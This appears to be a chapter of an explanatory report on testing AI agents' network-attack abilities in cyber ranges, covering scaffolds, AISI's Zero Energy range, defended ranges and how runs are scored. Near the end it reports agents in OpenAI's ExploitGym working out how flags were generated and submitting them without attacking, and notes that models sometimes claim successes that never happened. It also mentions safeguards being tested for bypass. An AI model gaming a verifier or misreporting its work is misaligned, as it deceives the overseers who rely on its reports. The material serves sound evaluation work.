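Some of the ability to link steps can come from the scaffold. Singer, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (2025), using MHBench, a set of ten emulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts. One copies the network breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, as described in public reports, and the agent's task is to collect data from 48 databases. MHBench contains only known weaknesses, such as published vulnerabilities and passwords left in plain text.

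The researchers first let models write ordinary commands, as in most scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had five attempts at each network. None reached all the goals in any network. The best result was from Sonnet 3.7, which got 11 of 25 files in one network. Each host in that network holds credentials for another, so the agent has to repeat the same kind of step many times.

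Singer and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Many commands had nothing to do with any possible route through the network. Others were the right step but contained a mistake, such as the wrong settings for a scan, which caused further failures.

They then built a scaffold called Incalmo, which lets the model choose from a small set of general actions: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, look for information on a host, or copy data out. Specialised programs called "expert agents" turn each choice into working commands. With Incalmo, the same three models reached at least some goals in nine of the ten networks. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 reached all the goals in five.

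Small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it. Incalmo helps with typing commands, but it also makes planning easier, because a model choosing among a few useful actions can't waste much time on irrelevant ones. One of the choices, "look for information on a host", would also remind an agent to search the wiki. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could already plan an attack without Incalmo.

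The models in this study are now very old, and newer ones need less help. Singer and colleagues expected that incremental updates to the models would not fundamentally change their results. But in the Cochise test described earlier, two frontier models took over a whole Windows network with a very simple scaffold. The two studies used different networks, so we can't measure the improvement exactly, but models clearly no longer need a specialised scaffold for some attacks on several machines.

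Incalmo would also help less in a range with unknown vulnerabilities, because its specialised software can only carry out attacks that someone has prepared. In the ordering company, it could probably handle step 4, where the agent uses a stored credential in the normal way. But it would have no prepared attack for a gateway that the company wrote itself, so the model would have to work out step 2 on its own. Testers who report a success with such a scaffold should say which steps the model worked out and which ones the scaffold was already built to perform.

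### Removing a link to test the range

A range may have a planted chain and still not require one. The agent might find a shortcut that the builders missed, and then a "four-step" range really tests two steps. The definition of a chain suggests a simple check, which is to break one link and see whether anyone can still reach the objective. For the ordering company, it would work like this:

1. Repair the gateway so that it rejects tracking codes as logins, and leave everything else running.
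2. Ask a strong agent or an experienced human tester to reach the marker in the database. Give them the network map and the source code, so that they have a good chance of finding any other route.
3. If they succeed, examine how they did it.
4. Restore the gateway, break the next link, and repeat.

The tester might discover that the orders service also accepts requests from the shop without an account. An agent could use this shortcut to complete the range without finding the gateway's flaw. The builders would have to close the shortcut before treating success as evidence that an agent can break an unfamiliar login system.

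Another route to the objective may be harmless if it replaces a step rather than skipping one, so the builders should check which it does. For example, if the network has two ways of getting an account, breaking either one leaves the objective within reach, but the agent still needs an account before it can attack the orders service. Failing to find a shortcut is weaker evidence than finding one, because the tester may have missed a shortcut that a better agent would find.

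The check wouldn't take many resources for a benchmark like RangeBench. Its 287 chains have three links each, so testing every link once in one size of network would take 861 runs of up to an hour each. Shortcuts could still exist in the other three sizes, since the surrounding machines differ.

Builders can also do the reverse and give the agent what it would have gained by completing a link. If the agent succeeds much more often when it starts with a customer account, getting past the gateway was its main obstacle. If its success rate barely changes, the difficulty comes later. In Cooling Tower, testers could have started Mythos Preview past the IT systems to see how it handled the industrial ones. Both checks depend on knowing the intended links, so they don't work for a range such as Zero Energy, which has no planted route.

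## Ranges with no planted route

Testers can remove or supply a link only if they know what the links are, and in some ranges nobody does. The builders secure the network as well as they can, set an objective, and leave no deliberate route to it. An agent that succeeds must have used something the builders overlooked.

For the ordering company, the builders would fix the flaws in the gateway and the orders service, restrict what the orders service can read, and still ask the model to get the marker from the database. The builders might not know how to get it themselves.

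With this design, builders can't favour the kinds of flaws they already know how to find, as they can when they plant the flaws themselves. The design also comes close to OpenAI's condition about new attacks on hardened targets, one of two conditions for "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. Hardened targets are systems whose owners have closed unnecessary openings and added protections. But when an agent fails, nobody may know whether there was a way in.

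### How AISI built Zero Energy

The main public example is Zero Energy, which AISI announced on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the architecture. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

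The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its three identity domains are separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An attacker who controls the office computers therefore doesn't automatically control the research systems.

Besides single sign-on, the protections that Help Net Security lists include:

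- a separate workstation for administrators' most sensitive work
- internal traffic that machines sign or encrypt
- endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for and blocks malicious programs

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the objective. This doesn't prove that no route existed, because a design review can miss mistakes that appear only once the machines are running.

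Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine that could connect to the network, with no login credentials or internet access. AISI told it only the objective, which was to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. This would give it control of the Windows systems there. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, the test ended at that point and did not assess whether the agents could also steal data or damage systems.

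### What the models did

AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its longest took nearly 59 hours.

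These costs cover only model usage, at OpenAI's prices on 17 November. TecnoAndroid notes that they leave out the computers that host the network and the system that monitors the agents. A tester has to pay for both, but a real attacker wouldn't, because the victim pays for its own network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. More runs would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't change the fact that all 23 successes came from one network.

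AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI now warns that models may become able to solve new ranges before builders finish them, as Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports.

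AISI describes the agents' conduct only in general terms. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They built or repaired their own tools. When an attempt failed, they tried to work out why and changed their approach. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and protocol analysis.

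AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign that the models have become better at solving unfamiliar problems on their own. That seems right, but the range may also be part of the reason. An agent in The Last Ones can make a lot of progress by recognising a planted weakness and using a familiar technique, so it has less need for original research. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same range is better evidence that the models themselves have changed.

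### How much the test conditions matter

The most important caveat is that the misconfigured router let the agents skip the outer hosts and directly contact even the domain controllers, the machines that run Active Directory. According to Mathur, AISI says the models therefore started from a position of "assumed compromise", a common term for tests in which the attacker is already inside the network.

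So Zero Energy provides almost no evidence that the models can get into a company's network from the internet, but it is still good evidence about what they can do once inside. At that point they still had no credentials and had to reach an administrator's account in the best-protected part of the network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and failed every time, so the mistake didn't make the range easy.

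Every successful run may have depended on the misconfigured router. The mistake is realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too, and it arguably isn't a defect in the test, because the design relies on agents finding things the builders overlooked. But until someone repeats the test with the router repaired, we can't tell how the models would do against a network without that mistake.

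Two other conditions made the Windows systems weaker than they could have been. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, which protects stored credentials, and this probably made lateral movement easier. The systems also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that installs updates promptly would have closed any flaws that Microsoft fixed in between.

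However, many companies don't install updates promptly. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's 2026 annual review by the technology trade association techUK, notes that even state-linked intruders often used vulnerabilities for which a fix was already available. For such companies, a test network two months behind on updates is realistic, or even more up to date than their own.

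The range also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. The agents had little reason to hide their activity, and a median run of 15 hours would have given a good team plenty of time to notice them. The result therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what they will do for a customer. The safeguards on the public versions make a real difference but are incomplete. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TecnoAndroid reports that in a separate evaluation, AISI found GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards easier to bypass. OpenAI then changed them, but AISI had not checked the changes when OpenAI published its documentation on 17 November.

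It is less clear whether the network's small size and tidiness helped the models. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud login service, real users or forgotten old systems. A cloud service might have blocked some attacks, but old systems and careless users would have given the agents more mistakes to exploit. A larger network has more to search, but also more places where mistakes can occur.

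AISI regards these results as a minimum estimate of the models' ability, and says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them.

Even with these caveats, the result is substantial. Both Astra models started with access to internal services but no credentials, and they repeatedly found their own routes to administrative control of a small, carefully secured, unmonitored Windows network.

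Constantin reports that AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. It does, but it isn't conclusive on its own, because the agents had a more favourable start than AISI intended, and recovering the hash of one named account is a more specific task than the "high level desired goal" in OpenAI's definition.

### The NCSC's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

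But he also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. His reasoning requires only that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, which the NCSC says may be the case.

The claim is modest and probably true. In the Cochise test, frontier models had already taken over a badly maintained Windows network. The inference is weakest on how attacks begin and how defenders respond, because Zero Energy tested neither. A company with many internal weaknesses may still be hard to enter. Haigh also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection only helps if they react in time.

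The NCSC's annual review, published a month before the Zero Energy results, might seem to suggest otherwise. According to techUK, the review covers 337 incidents and finds that most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC saw AI used in real attacks, but none of those uses made a new class of attack possible.

These findings are compatible with AISI's. The review describes what attackers have done, mostly with older models, while AISI tested what the newest models can do without safeguards. Attackers also have little reason to do original research when a known flaw will work. The ability the Astra models showed matters most for well-maintained networks, whose owners have so far relied on having no easy way in.

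Haigh expects open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach a similar level during 2027. He bases the forecast on AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. But AISI cautioned in its July comparison of open and closed models that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. The NCSC's practical advice, which depends less on the exact date, is that organisations should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

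### FrontierCyber and real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber applies the same principle to products that people use. Each of its 226 challenges has a security objective that a program can check. Some require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one in a realistic configuration.

Irregular compared two of the models that AISI later tested on Zero Energy.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
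|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, all levels | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. This could be chance or a peculiarity of these models, but the difficulty ratings may also be wrong. Irregular has to predict how hard a challenge is without knowing the solution, whereas the builders of a planted route can count its steps. Some Medium challenges may have no solution that any current attacker could find.

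Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries without giving technical details:

- In a widely used open-source database system, the model found a memory flaw that let it run code with the privileges of the database server. The flaw was present in the latest release.
- In a common browser's JavaScript engine, it found another memory flaw and ran code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack, so an attacker would need a second flaw to break out.
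- On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

Irregular is reporting the vulnerabilities to the affected companies and projects. These discoveries are more direct evidence of a threat to real systems than Zero Energy, where the company was imaginary. But each involves a single product, so they are weaker evidence about whether the model could cross a network.

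Irregular also says that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, but the two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Much of Zero Energy's strength came from how its builders arranged accounts, permissions and traffic, and some of the protections built into Windows were off. A fully hardened product would have all its own protections on. The browser attack, for example, worked only up to the point where the sandbox would normally have stopped it.

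### Why a failure is weak evidence

Astra failed to solve 140 of the FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular did not plant a flaw in each one, so the model may have missed 140 flaws, or there may have been far fewer to find.

Suppose a range has a usable route with probability *s*, and an agent finds the route in one run with probability *p* if there is one. The agent then succeeds with probability *sp* and fails with probability 1 − *sp*.

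Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to be strong, with *p* = 0.8, or weak, with *p* = 0.1. The table shows how likely we should think it is to be strong after seeing its results.

| Result | If a route certainly exists | If there is a 30% chance of a route |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 89% | 89% |
| One failure | 18% | 44% |
| Twelve failures in twelve runs | Almost 0% | 47% |

A success is equally strong evidence that the agent is strong in both columns. A strong agent is eight times as likely as a weak one to succeed, and doubt about whether a route exists reduces both probabilities by the same factor. A single failure is good evidence of weakness when a route certainly exists, but it barely changes our estimate when a route probably doesn't exist, because a strong agent would usually fail too.

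Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run uses the same network. In the second column, the estimate is slightly closer to 50% after twelve failures than after one. Even a weak agent would probably have found a route in twelve attempts, so there was most likely none to find. The chance that no route exists rises from 70% before the test to 81% after one failure and 94% after twelve.

This calculation simplifies by treating a route as something that either exists or doesn't. Any network running Windows almost certainly contains flaws that nobody has found, so some way in probably exists. But testers care whether a very good attacker could find and use one from the given starting point within the budget. A range that can't be solved in two hours may therefore be solvable in two days.

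The strength of a success as evidence also depends on how hard the route was to find. If the builders had left a password in a public folder, weak agents would succeed nearly as often as strong ones, and the 89% would be far too high. Builders who plant a route have some idea of its difficulty beforehand, but if they haven't planted one, they have to work out the difficulty afterwards from the records of the successful runs.

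Not knowing how many challenges are solvable matters less when comparing models. Any impossible FrontierCyber challenges would be impossible for both models, so they wouldn't change the finding that Astra solved about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. But we can't tell how close Astra is to the maximum, because its 86 successes could be nearly all the solvable challenges or fewer than half of them.

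### Making failures more informative

One remedy is to hire a human red team to attack the finished range. If the team reaches the objective, then the objective is achievable, and an agent's failure is much more informative. The team would also be more likely than reviewers to catch a mistake such as the misconfigured router, because red teamers work with the running network rather than the design.

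The builders then have to decide whether to close the route the team found. If they leave it open, the range has a known solution that nobody planted, which is probably best for measurement. If they close it, the network becomes more secure, but they are again unsure whether anyone can solve the range.

A red team's failure, though, is ambiguous for the same reason as an agent's. The builders could make it more convincing by giving the team a map of the network and the configuration of every machine. The main difficulty is time, because a fair human attempt could take weeks. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours is longer than a normal working week, and according to Infobae, both Astra models finished much faster than AISI's human evaluators had expected.

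Testers can also wait to see whether a better model solves the range. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, the range might have been impossible. The Astra results ruled that out, so Sol's failure now shows a limitation, at least with the time, computing power and set-up that AISI gave it. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34, so at least 52 of Sol's 192 failures were on challenges that a model could solve.

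This remedy costs little, but the answer may come too late for a decision about releasing the earlier model. Researchers will also publish more flaws in Zero Energy's old Windows systems. If AISI leaves the range unchanged, a model in 2027 may solve it using a flaw that wasn't public in 2026. That would not show that a model in 2026 could have found a route, so testers would need to check which flaws the later model used and when they became public.

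A larger budget is a quicker way to find out whether an agent just ran out of time. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit on AISI's ranges. Such progress is harder to see without planted steps, because testers can record which machines and accounts an agent controls but don't know whether these bring it closer to the objective.

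Control models help with both sides of the problem. A control is a comparison that should have a predictable result, and builders could use at least three:

1. **Run a weaker model on the same range.** If it succeeds as often as the strong one, the route is too easy to distinguish them. GPT-5.6 Sol served this purpose in Zero Energy, and its failures make the Astra results more impressive.
2. **Run the strong model on a copy with an easy planted flaw.** If it fails there too, the cause may be a broken tool, a refusal or a poor scaffold, and its failure on the real range means very little.
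3. **Repair what the successful agents used, and run the same models again.** If they still succeed, their ability doesn't depend on one lucky mistake.

AISI's plans for the next version of Zero Energy include something like the third control. It intends to strengthen the network's isolation, update the software, and test agents separately from outside and inside. If the Astra models still succeed from inside, the router can't have been essential to that part of the attack. If they fail from outside, AISI will again need a red team or a better model to find out whether there was a way in.

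## Adding defenders to the range

AISI ran Zero Energy without a security team, so an agent could make as many easily detected mistakes as its budget allowed. On many real networks, people or software watch for such mistakes. Builders can add four kinds of defence to a range, and each affects a test of chaining differently.

| Kind of defence | Example at the ordering company | Effect on the attacker's chain |
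|---|---|---|
| Passive hardening | The builders restrict what the orders service can read | Some steps become impossible before the run starts |
| Automated protection on each machine | Anti-virus software deletes files that it recognises as malicious | Some steps fail unless the attacker adapts |
| Honeypot (a false target) | A fake backup server raises an alarm when anyone logs in | Searching in the wrong place exposes the attacker |
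| Active defender | A person or AI agent reads the alarms and blocks the attacker's account | The attacker loses access it already had |

An active defender changes the task most because it can remove access that an attacker in an undefended range would usually keep. For example, if an agent takes the database credential from the orders service and the defender then changes it, the agent can no longer carry out step 4. The agent has to notice this, work out what it still controls, and find another way in.

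Defenders also make searching risky. In an undefended range, decoys only slow an agent down, but in a defended one they also give the defender more chances to catch it. In the earlier calculation, an agent that searched the ordering company at random examined about 82 services, or about 17 if the network had no decoys. If each service it examines carries a 1% chance that the defender notices and shuts it out, the agent finishes the search 44% of the time with the decoys and 84% of the time without them.

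### What honeypots add to hardening

Defenders who install honeypots usually harden the network too, so it can be hard to tell which measure stopped an attack. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the two using a small web service that kept records behind a secret key. The first version had a page that leaked the key, and the second had no such page. In the third, the page gave out a fake key, and the service cut off any client that used it. An AI agent attacked each version 20 times.

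The agent got the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the other 40, so removing the leak was enough to prevent the thefts. The fake key helped detect the agent, which used it in 19 of 20 sessions and lost its access. The agent ran on a very small model and knew in advance where to look, so we can infer little about leading models from these rates. The comparison is still a good one because, without the second version, the fake key would have appeared to prevent the thefts.

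The position of a honeypot matters too. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside a real leak instead of replacing it. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them and took the records. Two sessions are very few, but they suggest that honeypots off the attacker's route may have no effect on a capable attacker.

In another check, a client with a valid access token logged in to a honeypot, and the service was refusing that token within about 0.3 seconds, which closed the route. All 100 requests from a second client still succeeded.

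Honeypots rely on honest users never touching them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an AI agent playing a legitimate user had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a fake one it had found, and it lost its access as a result. A range that uses AI agents to imitate ordinary staff may therefore produce false alarms.

Attackers can also learn to recognise honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% when its prompt included clues to look for. Testers should therefore report what they tell the agent about honeypots. The honeypot's design may also matter. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that adapts its replies to the attacker's earlier actions, and compares it with fixed decoys against eight attacking agents.

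### Agents under pressure in AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues added defences such as anti-virus software, honeypots, and an AI defender to some of AgentCyberRange's networks. The AI defender reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. Some hosts also restart periodically, so an attacker can lose access unless it has prepared a way back in.

The attacking agents could recover after anti-virus software removed their tools, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them to a real security team.

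The models had little reason to be careful, though. Their prompt included the instruction to "iterate aggressively", and their score was based on the hosts they took over, with no penalty for alarms. They might set off fewer alarms if each one lowered their score.

The published results also don't give separate scores for defended and undefended networks, so we can't tell how much the defences helped. A fair comparison would test the same network with and without defences.

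### The same network with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, makes this comparison. The attacker was usually Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers used three tiers of environment:

- **Training labs.** Two Hack The Box labs have 2 and 15 machines. They don't allow testers to add a defender, so they only served to measure the attacker. Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in the larger lab, and the older Opus 4.5 solved the smaller one.
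- **MHBench.** Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks of up to 30 hosts, with an hour for each. The researchers then added defenders to two of these networks.
- **Commercial ranges.** One imitates a company with about 20 hosts. The other is a military intelligence scenario with about 15 hosts, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency.

The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers. The defender had administrator passwords and access to monitoring tools. On the commercial ranges, it also had a map of the network and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

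The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in the two MHBench networks.

| Defence | 6-host network | 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| A defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine made little difference, because the attacker could use similar machines nearby. Defending every machine appears completely effective, but in the larger network the defenders achieved this by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would take its own web shop offline. Unlike the Cyber Defence Exercise, this test scored only the flags, not whether services kept running.

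On the commercial ranges, the researchers counted the hosts that the attacker fully controlled.

| Defender | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13 hosts in 4 h 11 min | 16 hosts in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 hosts in 12 h 9 min | None in 6 h 53 min |
| alias2-mini | 11 of 13 hosts in 4 h 45 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

Each defended result comes from a single run, and the comparison probably makes the defenders look more effective than they were. The company network's undefended figure is the better of two sessions. In the other, the attacker took 6 hosts, the same number as when Opus 4.6 was defending, although crashed workstations held it back. On the military network, the attacker took 3 hosts in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours. That is a fairer comparison for the defended runs than 16 hosts in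 48 hours.

An attack on a defended network can also fail for reasons other than the defender. On the military network, the defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections.

The paper's headline claim is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to 0–55%, but several results in its tables are higher, including 21 of 30 flags (70%) and 11 of 13 hosts (85%). The more convincing finding is that a good defender can slow an attack. Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed on the company network, mostly by changing passwords. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools, and the attacker eventually used those tools to take control.

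All the authors have ties to companies that sell related products. Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES provides the commercial ranges. The authors did publish some unflattering results, including a run in which alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine.

### Twenty runs on two networks

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used the same two commercial ranges for a larger study in June. Opus 4.6 attacked with five prompts, each imitating a known state-backed hacking group. On each network, it faced either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini as the defender. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations once. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

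| Defender | Hosts taken in the company network | Hosts taken in the military network |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 (average 4.6) | 0 in all five runs |
| alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11 and 12 (average 9.8) | 0 in four runs, 2 in one |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs on the company network as successful attacks and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. They conclude that network layout decided the outcome, because the military network separates its parts more strictly.

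The division is less clear than this suggests. The attacker took over two hosts in one company run and two in one military run, but the company run counts as a successful attack and the military run as a successful defence. In the military run, the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. The networks also differ in more than layout, because the company's security tools still had their factory passwords. The researchers found that changing such passwords was the most effective thing a defender did. With only two networks, we can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the passwords.

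In these results, an attacker's score depended heavily on its opponent. In the company network, the same model took about twice as many hosts on average against alias2-mini as against Opus 4.6, so a tester who reported only one of these averages would give an incomplete picture of the attacker.

Detecting an attack wasn't enough to stop it. The fastest detection came after about 8 minutes, and the attacker still compromised all 12 hosts in that run. In three other company runs, the defender never noticed the attacker. Defensive software can even help an attacker. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took over the software the defenders used to manage their machines.

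The authors again include staff of Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, although the paper declares no competing interests.

### Repeatability against realism

Testers can restore a network to the same state before every run. An undefended network will then stay much the same until the attacker changes something. Defenders, however, may respond differently if the attacker's timing changes slightly, so two runs that began identically may involve quite different networks an hour later.

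Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, give some idea of how much this matters. They ran 134 two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines, restoring the same saved state each time. The attacker was an automated tool rather than a language model. They scored the damage it did by which machines it controlled and for how long.

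Without a defender, the version of the attacker that explored most widely did an average of 11,020 points of damage, with a standard deviation of 826. These runs had no simulated staff using the network. Against one trained defender, average damage fell to 3,816, but the standard deviation rose to 3,218, so testers would need about 15 times as many runs to estimate the average to within the same number of points. Two other automated defenders reduced both the damage and its standard deviation, so adding a defender doesn't always make results noisier. It does when the defender works well in some runs and badly in others.

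Nyberg and colleagues also counted the disruption that defenders caused by shutting down machines or cutting them off, which addresses the main weakness of the MHBench results. Against a more narrowly focused attacker, with simulated staff at work, damage came to 2,883 points when no one defended the network. With each of the three automated defenders, damage and disruption together came to between 5,812 and 13,205 points, largely because the defenders reacted to false alarms. The average for three human defenders was 2,956. The ranking depends on how heavily the scoring weighs disruption, but the results show that a defender can stop much of an attack and still leave the organisation worse off than if it had done nothing.

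Defended ranges also make it harder to compare scores over time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that they will stay challenging because attackers and defenders benefit from the same improvements in AI. If so, AI attackers could become far more dangerous to companies whose defences haven't changed, while their success rate on the range stays at 50% for years. Testers can avoid this by keeping one defender fixed, with the same model, prompt and tools, and testing against newer defenders separately.

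The best reply to these objections is that an undefended range doesn't represent many organisations. Balassone and colleagues included a defender in every run because a test without one can't show whether attackers can continue once somebody responds.

This is a strong argument for including defenders in tests that concern large, closely monitored organisations. It is weaker for small companies, where alarms may go off without anyone reading them and a hardened but unattended network may be the more realistic test. Running the same network with and without defenders would cover both cases and show how much of an attacker's success depends on nobody responding.

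The existing results may also overestimate defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attackers were noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which made them easy to detect. Both studies of the commercial ranges used Opus 4.6 as the attacker, so they don't show how defenders would do against the Astra models.

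## Scoring a run, unintended routes and isolation from the internet

To score any run on a range, with or without defenders, testers must decide what the agent achieved. They can't rely on the agent's own report, because language models sometimes claim successes that never happened. Testers therefore look for evidence that should exist only if the agent broke in.

### How a verifier works

The simplest evidence that an attack succeeded is a secret, called a flag, that the agent must submit. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit vulnerabilities, generates a new flag and keeps it where an agent can read it only after a successful attack, such as in a database entry. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded therefore has no flag to submit.

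The flag also has to be unpredictable. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its flags. Those agents could then produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. Builders can prevent this by generating every flag at random for each run.

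For web applications, AgentCyberRange requires agents to demonstrate each kind of flaw with a different effect. An agent that attacks a database has to reveal the random value mentioned earlier, and one that claims it can run a script in visitors' browsers has to make a message appear on the page.

On AgentCyberRange's networks, the agent has to write marker files on each host it takes over as evidence of ordinary or administrator access. The verifier regularly checks for these files.

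Writing a file doesn't always prove control of a machine. A flaw that only lets an attacker write files, like the one GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI, might be enough to create the ordinary marker. Liu and colleagues tell agents that markers placed through the software that runs the range don't count, and that "the scorer can tell". But the verifier they describe only checks whether the file exists, so enforcing this rule probably requires someone to read the record of the run.

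A verifier can also record progress along the route. At the ordering company, the builders could check the gateway's log for a login with a tracking code (step 2), put a random string where only the orders service can read it (step 3), and keep the final marker in the database (step 4). The prompt should mention only the final marker, because listing the other milestones would reveal that the gateway and the orders service matter. Finding that out is a large part of the test.

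### Credit for flaws that nobody listed

A verifier that checks only an attack's effect can't identify which flaw the agent used. If an application has database flaws on three pages, an agent could exploit one and claim all three. AgentCyberRange therefore gives credit only for attacks on listed addresses.

This prevents false credit but also excludes real discoveries. GPT-5.5 got no points for the ComfyUI flaw, although finding a flaw that nobody knew about is arguably better evidence of discovery than exploiting any flaw on the list. The scoring also fits poorly with the prompt, which says that the website may contain any number of vulnerabilities and asks the agent to exploit every possible one, without mentioning a list.

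*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a checker should test exactly what the task states. It reports an audit of 150 failures, in which checkers had wrongly rejected valid work in 16 cases. In half of those, the agent had found another correct way to do the task. These were ordinary tasks on websites and desktop computers, so the error rate for attacks may be quite different. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers may also miss valid alternative routes.

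The best compromise is probably to publish two scores. The first would count only listed flaws, which makes models easy to compare because they all face the same list. The second would count unlisted flaws that an expert has confirmed. It has no clear maximum, since nobody knows how many flaws remain, and it depends on how much time the experts have.

Builders could instead add confirmed discoveries to the list, but they would then have to rerun the older models. A list that grows from one model's discoveries will also favour that model.

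### Three scores for one run

Suppose an agent gets a customer account from the ordering company's gateway, then stops pursuing the orders service. It takes over three decoys in the service zone that still have factory passwords, then runs out of budget. The table compares this run with one that follows the planned route exactly.

| Score | The failed run | The planned route |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion | No | Yes |
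| Steps completed | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Machines controlled | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

If runs were scored by the number of machines controlled, the failed run would rank higher. The planned route requires control of only one machine, the orders service, because the database accepts a valid credential. Machine counts make more sense in AgentCyberRange, where the agents' task is to take over as many hosts as they can.

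Full completion is the best measure of whether the orders are safe, but it doesn't distinguish this run from one that never found the gateway. Counting steps separates the two runs, but it ignores the three decoys, which could matter a great deal in a real company.

When an agent takes a shortcut, its score depends on how the steps are counted. An agent that uses the shortcut described earlier, from the shop straight to the orders service, can read the marker after completing only steps 3 and 4. Under a simple count it scores two out of four, the same as the failed run. It scores zero if counting stops at the first missing step, and full marks if the score is based on the furthest step reached. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing which steps each run completed as well as the total.

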